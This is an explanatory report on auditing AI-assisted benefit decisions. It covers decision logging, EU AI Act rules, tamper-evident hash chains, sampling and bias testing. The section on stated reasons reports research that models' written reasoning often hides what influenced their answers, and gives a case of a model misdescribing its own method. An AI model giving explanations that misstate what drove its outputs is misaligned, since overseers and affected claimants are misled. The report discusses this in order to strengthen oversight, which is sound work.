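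The auditor can also measure how often a fault recurs. Suppose engineers run the saved prompt for case 41,207 another 50 times and the summary omits the claimant's denial in 21 of them. The estimated omission rate is 42%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 56%, so the omission was not a rare event. If the vendor has retired the original version, the engineers would be measuring a different model, and the result would be weak evidence of what went wrong in March.

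If the office chooses a language model with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it can archive the model and run it again years later. This may justify choosing a slightly weaker model for a high-impact decision.

### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

When asked why it wrote something, a language model will usually give a fluent answer, but that answer is more generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the output. Asking the model is therefore not a reliable substitute for this work.

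In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. An auditor who read the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

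*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traced the calculations inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models' explanations may more accurately reflect what caused their outputs. An auditor would have to test that for each model and task. Changing an input and running the system again gives better evidence of what caused a decision than any stated reason, although with a language model it takes many runs to separate the effect from chance.

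The office should still save the stated reasons, because a persuasive but false explanation may have convinced the caseworker. The office's letter to the claimant should be based on facts that the caseworker has verified.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the EU AI Act's rule on logs. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. For listed uses such as benefits and hiring, the rule applies from 2 December 2027.

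The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for a benefits model, so a vendor could probably comply with a log that omits the caseworker's reason, the letter and the appeal. The office would therefore need to specify its own decision record.

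Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the wording for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* for deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires.

Six months is too short a retention period for the invented office. If it deleted the record of case 41,207 in September, an auditor who reviewed the year's decisions the following January would find no record of it. The Act also requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for benefits should cover at least the time for appeals and the next audit. A German data protection blog, datenschutz notizen, treats the six months as a baseline for planning retention, but a manager who wants to save on storage could easily keep records for only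 that long.

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer can hardly explain a decision without a record of the individual case.

### Standards for logging

ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard that should fill in the details, is nearly complete. National bodies voted on the draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by June, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September.

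VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, summarises the earlier draft. Routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention can each trigger a log entry. The contents list published by DIN, Germany's standards body, includes unusual inputs, possible attacks, unwanted bias and drift in the model. The draft leaves the format open but offers a sample data structure. It also has rules on access for outsiders, who must be able to store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them.

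Judging by VDE's summary, the information to log is mostly for diagnosing faults: error codes, severity, retries and recovery steps. Engineers need these, but case 41,207 would have produced no error code, because every component worked. The office should log every decision, whether or not anything seems to have gone wrong.

A European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to give providers a presumption that they meet the Act's logging duty. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and relates it to the Act, because the international standard won't give that presumption by itself. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that the European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. If the schedule holds, providers will have about seven months to adopt the standard, minus the time the Commission takes to cite it in the Official Journal.

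### When the provider holds the evidence

The benefits office must explain its decision to the claimant, but other companies may hold much of the evidence. Its vendor runs the scoring model, a second company hosts the language model, and a third may supply the servers. Piernot and Jankov write that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Customers' software typically logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often omits the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration and thresholds.

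The EU AI Act only partly solves this. Each company has to keep the logs "under its control", so the office has no duty to keep logs that stay on the vendor's servers. If the vendor deletes them after six months, both may have obeyed the law, and the claimant still can't get an explanation. The office therefore needs contract terms such as these:

- The vendor sends a complete technical record with every score, in a format the office can read without the vendor's software.
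- Every output carries a dated version identifier, and the vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing anything that could affect results.
- The vendor keeps each retired version in working order until the time for appeals and audits has passed, and replays a case within ten working days of a request.
- Auditors and regulators can examine the model and its logs, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.
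- The vendor suspends deletion when the office notifies it of a dispute.
- The vendor obtains matching terms from its own suppliers, and hands over all records if the contract ends or the company fails.

Receiving the records immediately is safer than having a right to request them, because a vendor in a dispute or in bankruptcy may be slow to respond. But the office then has to store and protect them.

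Vendors often object that this would expose trade secrets or help people cheat the model. These are reasonable grounds for not publishing the model, but an auditor bound by confidentiality can examine it privately. A bigger difficulty is that a small office can't dictate terms to one of the largest technology companies, particularly once the office's staff depend on the product. The office should put the terms in the invitation to tender and, if nobody accepts them, choose another supplier or a model it can run itself.

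### Making changes to the log detectable

Suppose the office keeps excellent records, but a manager edits some of them after a newspaper reports on wrongful stops. An ordinary database might show no trace of the changes. Cryptographers have developed ways to make such edits detectable, most of them well before current AI systems existed. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) traces early designs for secure audit logs to Schneier and Kelsey and to Bellare and Yee.

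The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. If an outsider holds the hash of case 41,207, the office can't alter the record without the outsider finding out.

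The office could link its records by including each hash in the next one. *Mandato* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what AI agents may do, uses the formula

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two together, and H is the hash function. If a manager edits record 100, its hash changes, and so does every later one. Removing a record from the middle or changing the order also breaks the chain.

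A hash chain has two weaknesses. A manager who controls the whole log can edit record 100 and quickly recalculate all the later hashes. Someone can also delete the latest entries. The check in *PerceptFence* detects edits and reordering, but it accepts a log shortened in this way, and even an empty one. An outsider who holds a recent hash can detect both kinds of tampering.

A Merkle tree makes it easy to check a single record against such an outside copy. With four records, A to D, the office hashes each one, then hashes A's and B's hashes together and C's and D's together. It hashes those two results together to get a single code, the root. To prove that B is in the tree, the office gives the auditor B, the hash of A, and the combined hash of C and D. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with the outside copy.

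Each extra level doubles the number of records that fit. Fifteen levels hold 32,768 records and 16 hold 65,536, so the invented office's 60,000 records need 16. Proving that case 41,207 is among them takes at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, and discloses no other claimant's record. *Right to History* (2026) cites Crosby and Wallach's finding that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes only 3 KB. It also describes consistency proofs, which show that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. The public log of certificates that identify secure websites uses both kinds of proof.

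The root offers little protection until someone outside the office has a copy. Amazon's CloudTrail service protects the integrity of cloud logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that users have to trust Amazon, which is a problem if Amazon is a party to the dispute. The benefits office has the same problem in every dispute with a claimant. Each night it could publish the root or send it to a court, an audit institution or a timestamping service. *Mandato* proposes using timestamps from a provider qualified under EU law, because courts presume those timestamps are accurate unless someone shows otherwise. Everyone should be able to check that they have the same root, or the office could show different logs to different people.

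Entries remain vulnerable until the next root is published. If roots are published nightly, a manager could change the afternoon's decisions before midnight. A power cut could also erase a decision that the software had made but not yet saved. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies how software can acknowledge a recorded decision and recover that record after a failure. To guard against such a loss, the office could wait to stop any payment until the log confirms that it has stored the record.

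### Checking that the log is true and complete

None of these techniques can establish that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If a caseworker ticks "letter read" without reading the claimant's letter, the log will keep the false entry unchanged.

A hash cannot reveal a decision that nobody logged. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify that the log is complete without trusting its operator. This is true for records already included in a published root, but if a caseworker stops a payment by telephone, the log might contain no record of it.

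The office should number claims consecutively as they arrive, before the model scores them, and require an entry for each number from 1 to 60,000. If a claim is withdrawn, the office should still record what happened to it in an entry. An auditor can then find missing entries by looking for gaps in the numbers, but this won't reveal claims that never received a number.

To find those cases, the auditor can compare the log with records that another organisation keeps. Suppose the log contains 3,000 stopped payments and the treasury's payment records contain 3,036. The auditor matches them by case number:

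| | Payments |
|---|---|
| In both the log and the treasury's records | 2,995 |
| Only in the log | 5 |
| Only in the treasury's records | 41 |

The totals differ by 36, but there are 46 mismatches. The five payments that appear only in the log continued by mistake after a caseworker had decided to stop them. Of the 41 that appear only in the treasury's records, 29 ended because the claimant had died or had closed the claim. The other 12 are unexplained, and those claimants may have lost their benefits through a process that bypassed the log and perhaps the review as well. Comparing only the totals could have missed these cases if the number of payments found only in the log had equaled the number found only in the treasury's records.

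The auditor should make similar comparisons with the postal contractor's list of letters and with the tribunal's list of appeals. If staff can edit both lists being compared, agreement between them proves much less.

### Proving which model ran

A vendor that refuses to let anyone replay its model, even under a confidentiality agreement, can use zero-knowledge proofs instead. The vendor first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, a code that fixes the model's contents without revealing them. With each score, it supplies a proof that the committed model produces that score from the claimant's data. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

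This proof would catch a vendor that showed auditors a carefully tested model and used a cheaper one for real claims. It would not show that the model was accurate, that the data were true, or that the caseworker considered the result. In case 41,207, it would have confirmed that the correct model was used, even though the income it scored belonged to someone else.

Proofs for large models have been slow to generate. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported taking just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported taking less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. At those rates, proving 60,000 runs one after another would take about 625 days for the large model and 17 days for GPT-2. Proving times have probably fallen since, and the benefits office's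 scoring model is likely to be much smaller than either.

For most offices, leaving a copy of the model with an independent body and replaying a sample of cases would be cheaper than using zero-knowledge proofs. Auditors would also learn more, because they could test the model on new inputs. Zero-knowledge proofs make most sense when the vendor won't entrust the model to anyone, or when every decision needs checking.

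### Privacy, deletion and testing for bias

A complete set of decision records is also a detailed file on 60,000 people, covering their income, family circumstances and sometimes their health. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary, but auditors usually want more data kept for longer.

*PerceptFence* logs information about each decision but not the text on the screen. This protects users if the log leaks, but an auditor could not replay a benefits decision from such a log. The office could instead put only hashes in the tamper-evident log and keep the forms and letters in an encrypted store with tighter access and a deletion date. *Mandato* uses hash commitments in this way, so that an organisation can disclose a value later without keeping bulk personal data in the log.

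A plain hash is not enough to hide data that can be guessed. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly and see which one matches. The office should add a long random number to each item before hashing it and keep that number with the original data. If it later deletes the number and the data, the chain still passes its checks, but nobody can recover the birth date from it.

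Deletion also removes evidence. After deleting the record for case 41,207, the office can show that the record existed but not what it contained. Claimants can ask for erasure under the GDPR, but the exceptions include data an organisation needs for a legal obligation or for legal claims. The office could keep full records until the period for appeals and audits ends, then keep only the few fields it needs for long-term statistics. It should suspend deletion for any case in dispute.

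Managers can also use logs to monitor staff. Once caseworkers know that managers count the minutes a file stays open, some will leave files open while they do something else, making the figure less useful to an auditor. Limiting who can see individual times, and banning their use for pay or discipline, would reduce that incentive.

Testing for bias creates a sharper conflict, because the office can't find out whether it wrongly stops more payments to disabled people without knowing who is disabled. The GDPR gives special protection to some kinds of personal data, including data on health, ethnic origin and religion. Age, sex and the language of an application are also personal data but don't have this special protection, so the office can more easily use them to test for bias.

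The EU AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. Its preamble gives the example of biased risk-scoring tools that keep some groups from getting public permits. The processing still has to be strictly necessary, so the office should first consider whether less sensitive data would be enough.

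If they wouldn't, the office can keep the sensitive data apart from the decision records, under a separate key, and let a small testing team link the two by case number. The team would report only group totals, and neither the caseworkers nor the scoring model would have access to the sensitive data.

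## Carrying out an independent audit

Complete decision records protect claimants only when someone competent and independent examines them. An audit of the hypothetical benefits office would take roughly ten steps. The steps overlap because an auditor who finds something odd in the files may have to go back and widen the scope.

| Step | What it produces | Sign of a weak one |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of engagement | Signed agreement on purpose, fee, access and publication | The office can veto the report |
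| Scope | Model versions, period, decisions and people that the audit covers | "The AI system", with no version or dates |
| Criteria | Statements that the auditor can find true or false | Words such as "appropriate", with no limit |
| Access | List of every request for data, systems and interviews, with the response | No mention of anything the office refused |
| Risk assessment | Ranked list of ways the system could harm people | The same list would fit any organisation |
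| Tests of controls | Result for each control, including failures | Written policies are the only evidence |
| Tests of decisions | Results for a random sample of cases | The office picked the cases |
| Findings | Criterion, evidence, cause and effect for each failure | Recommendations without evidence |
| Opinion | Conclusion, level of assurance and reservations | A clean opinion despite missing evidence |
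| Follow-up | Dated check of each recommendation | The office alone decides what counts as done |

Mistakes in the first four steps usually do the most damage, because later testing can't make up for records the auditor never saw.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may redact

If the benefits office picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason not to upset the office, especially when hoping for next year's contract. Paying a fixed fee whatever the result removes only part of that pressure. It would be better for the legislature to choose the auditor for a single term of several years and to bar the auditor from selling the office advice during that time. Otherwise the auditor could have to judge a review procedure that it helped to design.

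The office has good reasons to remove some details from the published report, such as claimants' names or the exact inputs a fraudster could change to avoid a flag. The agreement should list the acceptable reasons, set a deadline of perhaps 20 working days, and let the auditor mark every deletion. The legislature should receive the complete version. Without such terms, the office could redact embarrassing findings or delay publication until public interest has faded.

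Accreditation is not yet much help in choosing an auditor. Kim and colleagues describe standardised training and accreditation for AI auditors as being at an early stage. A firm accredited to certify management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 may have no experience of testing benefit decisions. Whoever hires the auditor therefore has to check that the team can test a model and draw a statistical sample, and that at least one member knows benefits law.

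Public audit offices avoid the worst conflicts of interest because the bodies they examine neither choose nor pay them. But they can examine only a few systems. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 Dutch government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the interior ministry to parliament, reports that the court examines three algorithms a year. At that rate, examining all 433 systems would take more than 140 years.

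### Scope and criteria

A sensible scope for the invented office would cover the year's 6,000 flags, the resulting 3,000 payment stops, the model versions and thresholds in use, and the appeals. An auditor interested mainly in wrongful stops could leave out the 54,000 unflagged claims, but would have to state that the audit did not look for mistaken claims the model missed.

Auditors can usually start from existing criteria. In 2021 GAO published an accountability framework with 31 key practices, with nine on governance, eight on data, nine on performance and five on monitoring. Each practice comes with questions for the agency and procedures for the auditor. For example, one monitoring practice requires an agency to set a limit on how much drift it will accept in its data and model. The agency chooses the limit, so the auditor has to check that one exists and judge whether it is reasonable.

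The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have a joint guide to auditing machine learning, which follows a model from project planning and data through development to use. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) also developed its own framework in 2021 because the government had no basic requirements for algorithms. Its 2022 report covers governance, model and data, privacy, IT management and ethics. GAO describes what good management looks like, while the Dutch auditors start from specific risks and, in their recent work, grade how much of each risk remains after the organisation's controls. These grades help readers see which gaps are serious.

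The Netherlands Court of Audit applied this framework in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) and found that three algorithms met all the basic requirements and six did not. The auditors chose algorithms from different fields that had a large impact or high risk, so this failure rate can't be assumed to hold for Dutch government algorithms in general.

One of the six was the police's Criminality Anticipation System (CAS), which forecast where and when crime was likely. The minister responsible objected to the criteria in a reply to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2022). The court had faulted the police under the GDPR for not assessing the system's effects on data protection. The minister pointed out that police data come under a separate law, which the police had concluded did not require an assessment for CAS. Whoever was right, the two sides should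 have settled which law applied before testing began. The objection also did not address the more serious finding that the police did not check CAS for bias.

### What each kind of access can establish

An auditor with only query access can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Diakopoulos treats this as the minimum for auditing a model. At the invented office, the auditor could submit 500 pairs of made-up claims, identical except for the claimant's district. If the scores differ within pairs, the district affects the score. The auditor still wouldn't know why the model learned this, or whether caseworkers correct for it.

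Queries are also a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault affects one claim in 10,000, an auditor who submits 299 random claims has only a 3% chance of encountering it.

An auditor with access to the model's internals, such as its code and parameters, can search for such faults more directly. With a simple scoring model, the auditor can see which inputs raise the score and work out which claimants would fare worst. The parameters of a large language model are much harder to interpret, but an auditor who has them can run experiments. Diakopoulos gives the example of training a model further to see whether this removes its guardrails. To judge whether the past investigations in the training data were fair, though, the auditor needs the data itself and the people who know how investigators chose their cases, because the internals don't show this.

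An auditor can also learn from documents and staff who lowered a threshold and why, which tests the developers ran and then dropped, and what caseworkers do when they are short of time. Staff may misremember or protect themselves, so the auditor should compare their accounts with the logs. An auditor who has only documents and interviews can describe the office's procedures in detail without knowing how the model behaves.

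Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that outside auditors often get only query access. They see internal auditors' ability to examine training data and earlier versions of a model as an important advantage. A public auditor can sometimes examine a system just as closely. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reports that the algorithms it examined were not black boxes and that auditors could analyse them.

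Outsourcing caused the Dutch auditors more trouble. When the Algemene Rekenkamer looked for proof of one algorithm's quality, the responsible minister had no information and referred the auditors to the supplier. In the 2022 audit, the National Office for Identity Data could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. The invented office's auditor would therefore have to rely on the clause the office wrote into its contract, which gives the right to examine the vendor's model and logs.

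### Deciding what to test

An auditor can't test everything, so the next step is to work out where the system is most likely to do serious harm. Safety engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, listing the ways a system could fail and rating each for likelihood and severity. At the invented office, matching a claimant with someone else's payroll record might be uncommon but severe, because the claimant could lose their income, while a spelling mistake in a letter would be common and trivial. The auditor would spend most of the time on failures like the payroll mismatch, and look for the control meant to prevent each one.

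Controls that software enforces are quick to test. If the system should block any change to the threshold that lacks two managers' approval, the auditor can try to change it with only one. But the result holds for the rest of the year only if nobody altered the software or gave themselves extra rights, which is why auditors spend so much time on access lists. Six of the nine Dutch organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An auditor can't rely on automated controls in such an organisation and has to check many more individual decisions instead.

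Auditors need to test controls that depend on people against a sample of cases, and those controls need to leave a record. In a reply published by the Tweede Kamer, the minister said that most of the police controls the court had marked down did exist, but that the court considered them poorly documented. That may well be true, but an auditor can't give credit for a check that nobody recorded. The audit report should distinguish a check that never took place from one the auditor couldn't confirm, because the first calls for a new procedure and the second may only need better records.

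### How many decisions to check

Suppose a criterion requires caseworkers to open the claimant's reply before stopping payment. If a share *p* of stops fail this test, the chance that *n* randomly drawn stops all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 5%, the chance of drawing 59 records without a failure is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. If the rate were higher, a sample with no failures would be even less likely. An auditor who finds no failures in 59 records can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. To state with the same confidence that it is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 records without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same sample sizes, 60 and 300.

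The size of the organisation hardly affects how many records an auditor needs to check. The 299 records would be enough for an office that makes millions of decisions, and 284 would be enough for the invented office, which stopped only 3,000 payments.

These numbers are smaller than many people expect, but even after 59 clean records, almost 150 of the 3,000 stops could still be faulty. If one of the 59 records fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 7.8%, and the auditor would have needed 93 records with no more than one failure to conclude that it was below 5%. The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps adding records until the result looks acceptable can't claim 95% confidence.

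The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor notices half of them, 59 clean records show only that the rate is below 10%. A random sample of all stops may include very few people who applied in a second language, so the auditor needs a separate sample to draw conclusions about them.

None of this works if the office chooses the records. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 stops (20%) failed the test. A random sample of 59 would miss all 600 about twice in a million attempts, but a manager could always pick 59 records from the 2,400 stops that passed. The manager could do the same if only 59 stops had passed and 2,941 had failed, so 59 chosen records that all pass are compatible with any failure rate from zero to 98%. With 299 chosen records, the upper limit would still be 90%.

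Even when the manager is honest, staff asked for typical cases tend to hand over complete, tidy files, which often come from cases that the caseworker handled carefully.

To draw a proper sample, the auditor first gets the full list of payment stops, including any that appear only in the treasury's records. The auditor then picks cases using random numbers generated after the office has handed over the list. If the office can't find the file for a selected case, the auditor should count it as a failure, because replacing it with another file would let the office hide its worst cases by losing them.

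### From failures to an opinion

In this invented example, the auditor checks 299 of the office's 3,000 stops for the year and finds 14 in which nobody opened the claimant's reply. The estimated failure rate is 4.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%, or roughly 80 to 230 stops over the year.

The finding should also explain the cause, if the auditor can establish it. For example, the caseworker's screen might show the model's summary next to a button that stops payment, while the reply is two clicks away. In that case, moving the button might achieve more than retraining the model. The office should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, and the auditor should record any finding that changed as a result.

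Auditors also have to consider the effects of their recommendations. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) warns that switching off an algorithm carries its own risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

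Accountants have several alternatives to a clean opinion. They give a qualified opinion when the subject meets the criteria except in some specific respect, and an adverse one when the failures are too widespread to treat as an exception. If they can't get enough evidence, they decline to give an opinion. If the office's criteria allowed at most 1% of stops to go ahead with the reply unopened, 14 failures in 299 would rule out a clean opinion. A qualified opinion might be right if all 14 came from one badly trained team. If the vendor had also refused to hand over the training data, the auditor could decline to give an opinion on the data and still give one on the caseworkers' reviews.

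### An internal procedure and its successor

Researchers have tried to turn steps like these into a procedure that any competent team could follow. Raji and colleagues, eight of whose nine authors worked at Google, wrote one for companies to use on their own products before launch. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors review the intended use and assess its likely effects on society.
2. **Mapping.** They identify who built what, interview those people, and begin the analysis of possible failures.
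3. **Artifact collection.** They gather the documents that development should have produced, including "datasheets" on the origin of the data and "model cards" on the model's performance and intended uses.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, then rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's ethical principles, agree on remedies with the engineers, and write a report backed by a full history of the design.

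The paper applies this to two hypothetical products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. It might not work for people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people, even though it seems harmless. The other product screens reports of child abuse, where a missed case could lead to a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family. An audit of this tool might lead the company to cancel the project.

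The procedure's main weakness is that employees judge their employer's product against their employer's principles. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find such principles vague and that internal audits can turn into reputation management. They want internal audits to supplement outside scrutiny, partly by producing documents that outsiders can examine later.

Kim and colleagues built on this work in 2026 with a procedure for outsiders. They required it to examine both how people built a system and what resulted, cover every stage and everyone involved, give clear instructions, lead to concrete recommendations, and come with evidence that it works. They found such evidence especially rare, since an earlier review had found no sign of it for about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI.

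Their materials consist of a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each role, a grading table and a report template. The table has separate grades for process and outcome, from "lagging" through "basic" and "intermediate" to "industry-leading". At the benefits office, a detailed written plan for handling appeals could earn a high grade for process while the appeals themselves earned a low one for outcome.

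The weakest grade determines the overall rating. If the assessors can't grade an item because they lack access, the system gets the lowest of four ratings. A single "lagging" grade gives it the second lowest. A company therefore can't use excellent documentation to make up for having no way to appeal, or improve its rating by withholding evidence. But a system with one minor fault can get the same rating as a system with twenty grave ones, so readers need the full table.

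Many grades also depend on whether a team did "some" or "most" of something, and two assessors could easily disagree about which applies. In one row, a team gets the top grade if stakeholders' input "has not been incorporated", which is evidently a drafting error.

### Two small trials

Kim and colleagues tried their procedure on a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm and on one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the tagging tool and seven about the housing tool, for one to two hours each.

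The firm had already abandoned the tagging tool. Managers had wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. The developers had not adequately consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The housing tool was still in testing. A staff member who used it wanted to know how it affected people later in the process but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on it, and some of the earlier teams' knowledge was lost when they left.

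These findings are useful, and a test of the models alone would probably have missed them. They support the researchers' advice to bring in outsiders early. But the trials included no comparison, so they don't establish that the procedure works better than a few hours of sensible questions from any experienced outsider. The researchers ran the trials themselves and used the first to develop the materials. They also didn't interview any of the people who needed housing.

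The trials tested only half of the procedure. The researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documentation needed to grade outcomes in either case. Under a strict reading of their own rules, both systems would have received the lowest rating because of inadequate access.

Six experts in AI auditing or governance also reviewed the procedure. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn, but they judged it from a ten-minute presentation, and the researchers had recruited them through professional contacts. Some warned that different assessors might reach different judgements. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for outside assurance. Kim and colleagues rightly call their evidence exploratory. Their funders included a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance, so a trial by a team with no stake in the result would be especially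 valuable.

### What happens after the report

Organisations can leave even simple recommendations undone for years. In December 2023, GAO recommended that the US Department of Veterans Affairs complete and correct its AI inventory. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, told Congress in September 2025 that the department had still not done so. At the invented benefits office, the auditor should return after perhaps six months and check a new random sample of payment stops made since the office changed the caseworkers' screen, rather than rely on a manager's assurance that the problem is solved.

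After the 2022 audit, the Dutch state secretary for digitalisation promised to work with the organisations on their shortcomings, but the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. By February 2026, the newspaper NRC had reported that the police had quietly stopped using CAS. The justice minister, Van Weel (2026), answered an MP's questions about the report. Abandoning a system can be a good response to an audit, but doing so quietly prevents other users of similar systems from learning from it.

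In May 2026, the court published an audit of another police system, iTrechter, which searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that may indicate crime. For the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, the auditors looked at how a team that patrols major roads uses the system, and checked 48 risks. The police controlled most of them fully or partly. A prosecutor has to approve each search profile in advance, and no profile may run for longer than a year.

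But the police had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, which the court said the law required. The court had criticised the same gap in CAS four years earlier. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the court told MPs that about half of the profiles it examined lacked an explicit justification for the personal data they used. The police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can occur when a profile doesn't mention ethnicity but still picks out one group far more often than others.

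The road team did not record what its hits led to, so nobody could establish how many hits officers followed up, or how many of those were justified. The audit gives readers reason to trust the approval of profiles, but until the police record the result of each hit, neither the court nor anyone else can work out how often iTrechter leads officers to stop innocent drivers.

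## Testing decisions for error and unequal treatment

If an office records what each flag led to, an auditor can work out how often the system is wrong and whether its mistakes affect some groups more than others. The auditor should first check what the developers trained the model to predict, because a model can be accurate at predicting the wrong thing.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

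The best-known example comes from American hospitals, many of which use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program at a large academic hospital. It compared the program's scores with the medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The program did not use race as an input. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for help.

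At the cut-off for automatic help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Yet the program predicted the next year's medical costs well, as its developers had trained it to do. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so an auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. The bias arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This was partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care.

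The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, report that changing the target raised the share from 17.7% to 46.5%, but those figures come from a simulation. In it, the original researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by retraining.

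Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%.

The hypothetical benefits office could have a similar problem. Its model flags claims that resemble past claims that "proved wrong". If "proved wrong" means that investigators stopped payment, the model predicts investigators' decisions, including their mistakes. And if investigators never looked for people the office had underpaid, the model won't flag them.

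### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

The simplest test for unequal treatment compares how often an outcome happens to each group:

selection rate = people in the group who get the outcome ÷ everyone in the group

impact ratio = one group's selection rate ÷ the comparison group's selection rate

US regulators have used such ratios in employment since the 1970s, and New York City requires them for some hiring tools. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 threshold.

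Suppose the benefits office compares two groups of claimants. The model flagged 3,200 of group A's 40,000 claims and 2,800 of group B's 20,000. In each group, caseworkers stopped payment on half the flagged claims.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, as a share of claims | 92% | 86% | 0.93 |
| Flagged, as a share of claims | 8% | 14% | 1.75 |
| Flagged without a stopped payment, as a share of claims | 4% | 7% | 1.75 |
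| Payment stopped, as a share of flags | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The office passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.93, although people in group B are 75% more likely to face an investigation. It passes because most claims in both groups go unflagged. The flag rate in group B could rise to 26%, more than three times group A's, before the ratio fell below 0.8. The rule makes more sense in hiring, where the outcome people want is usually the rarer one. Being flagged is what harms claimants, so the office should compare flag rates.

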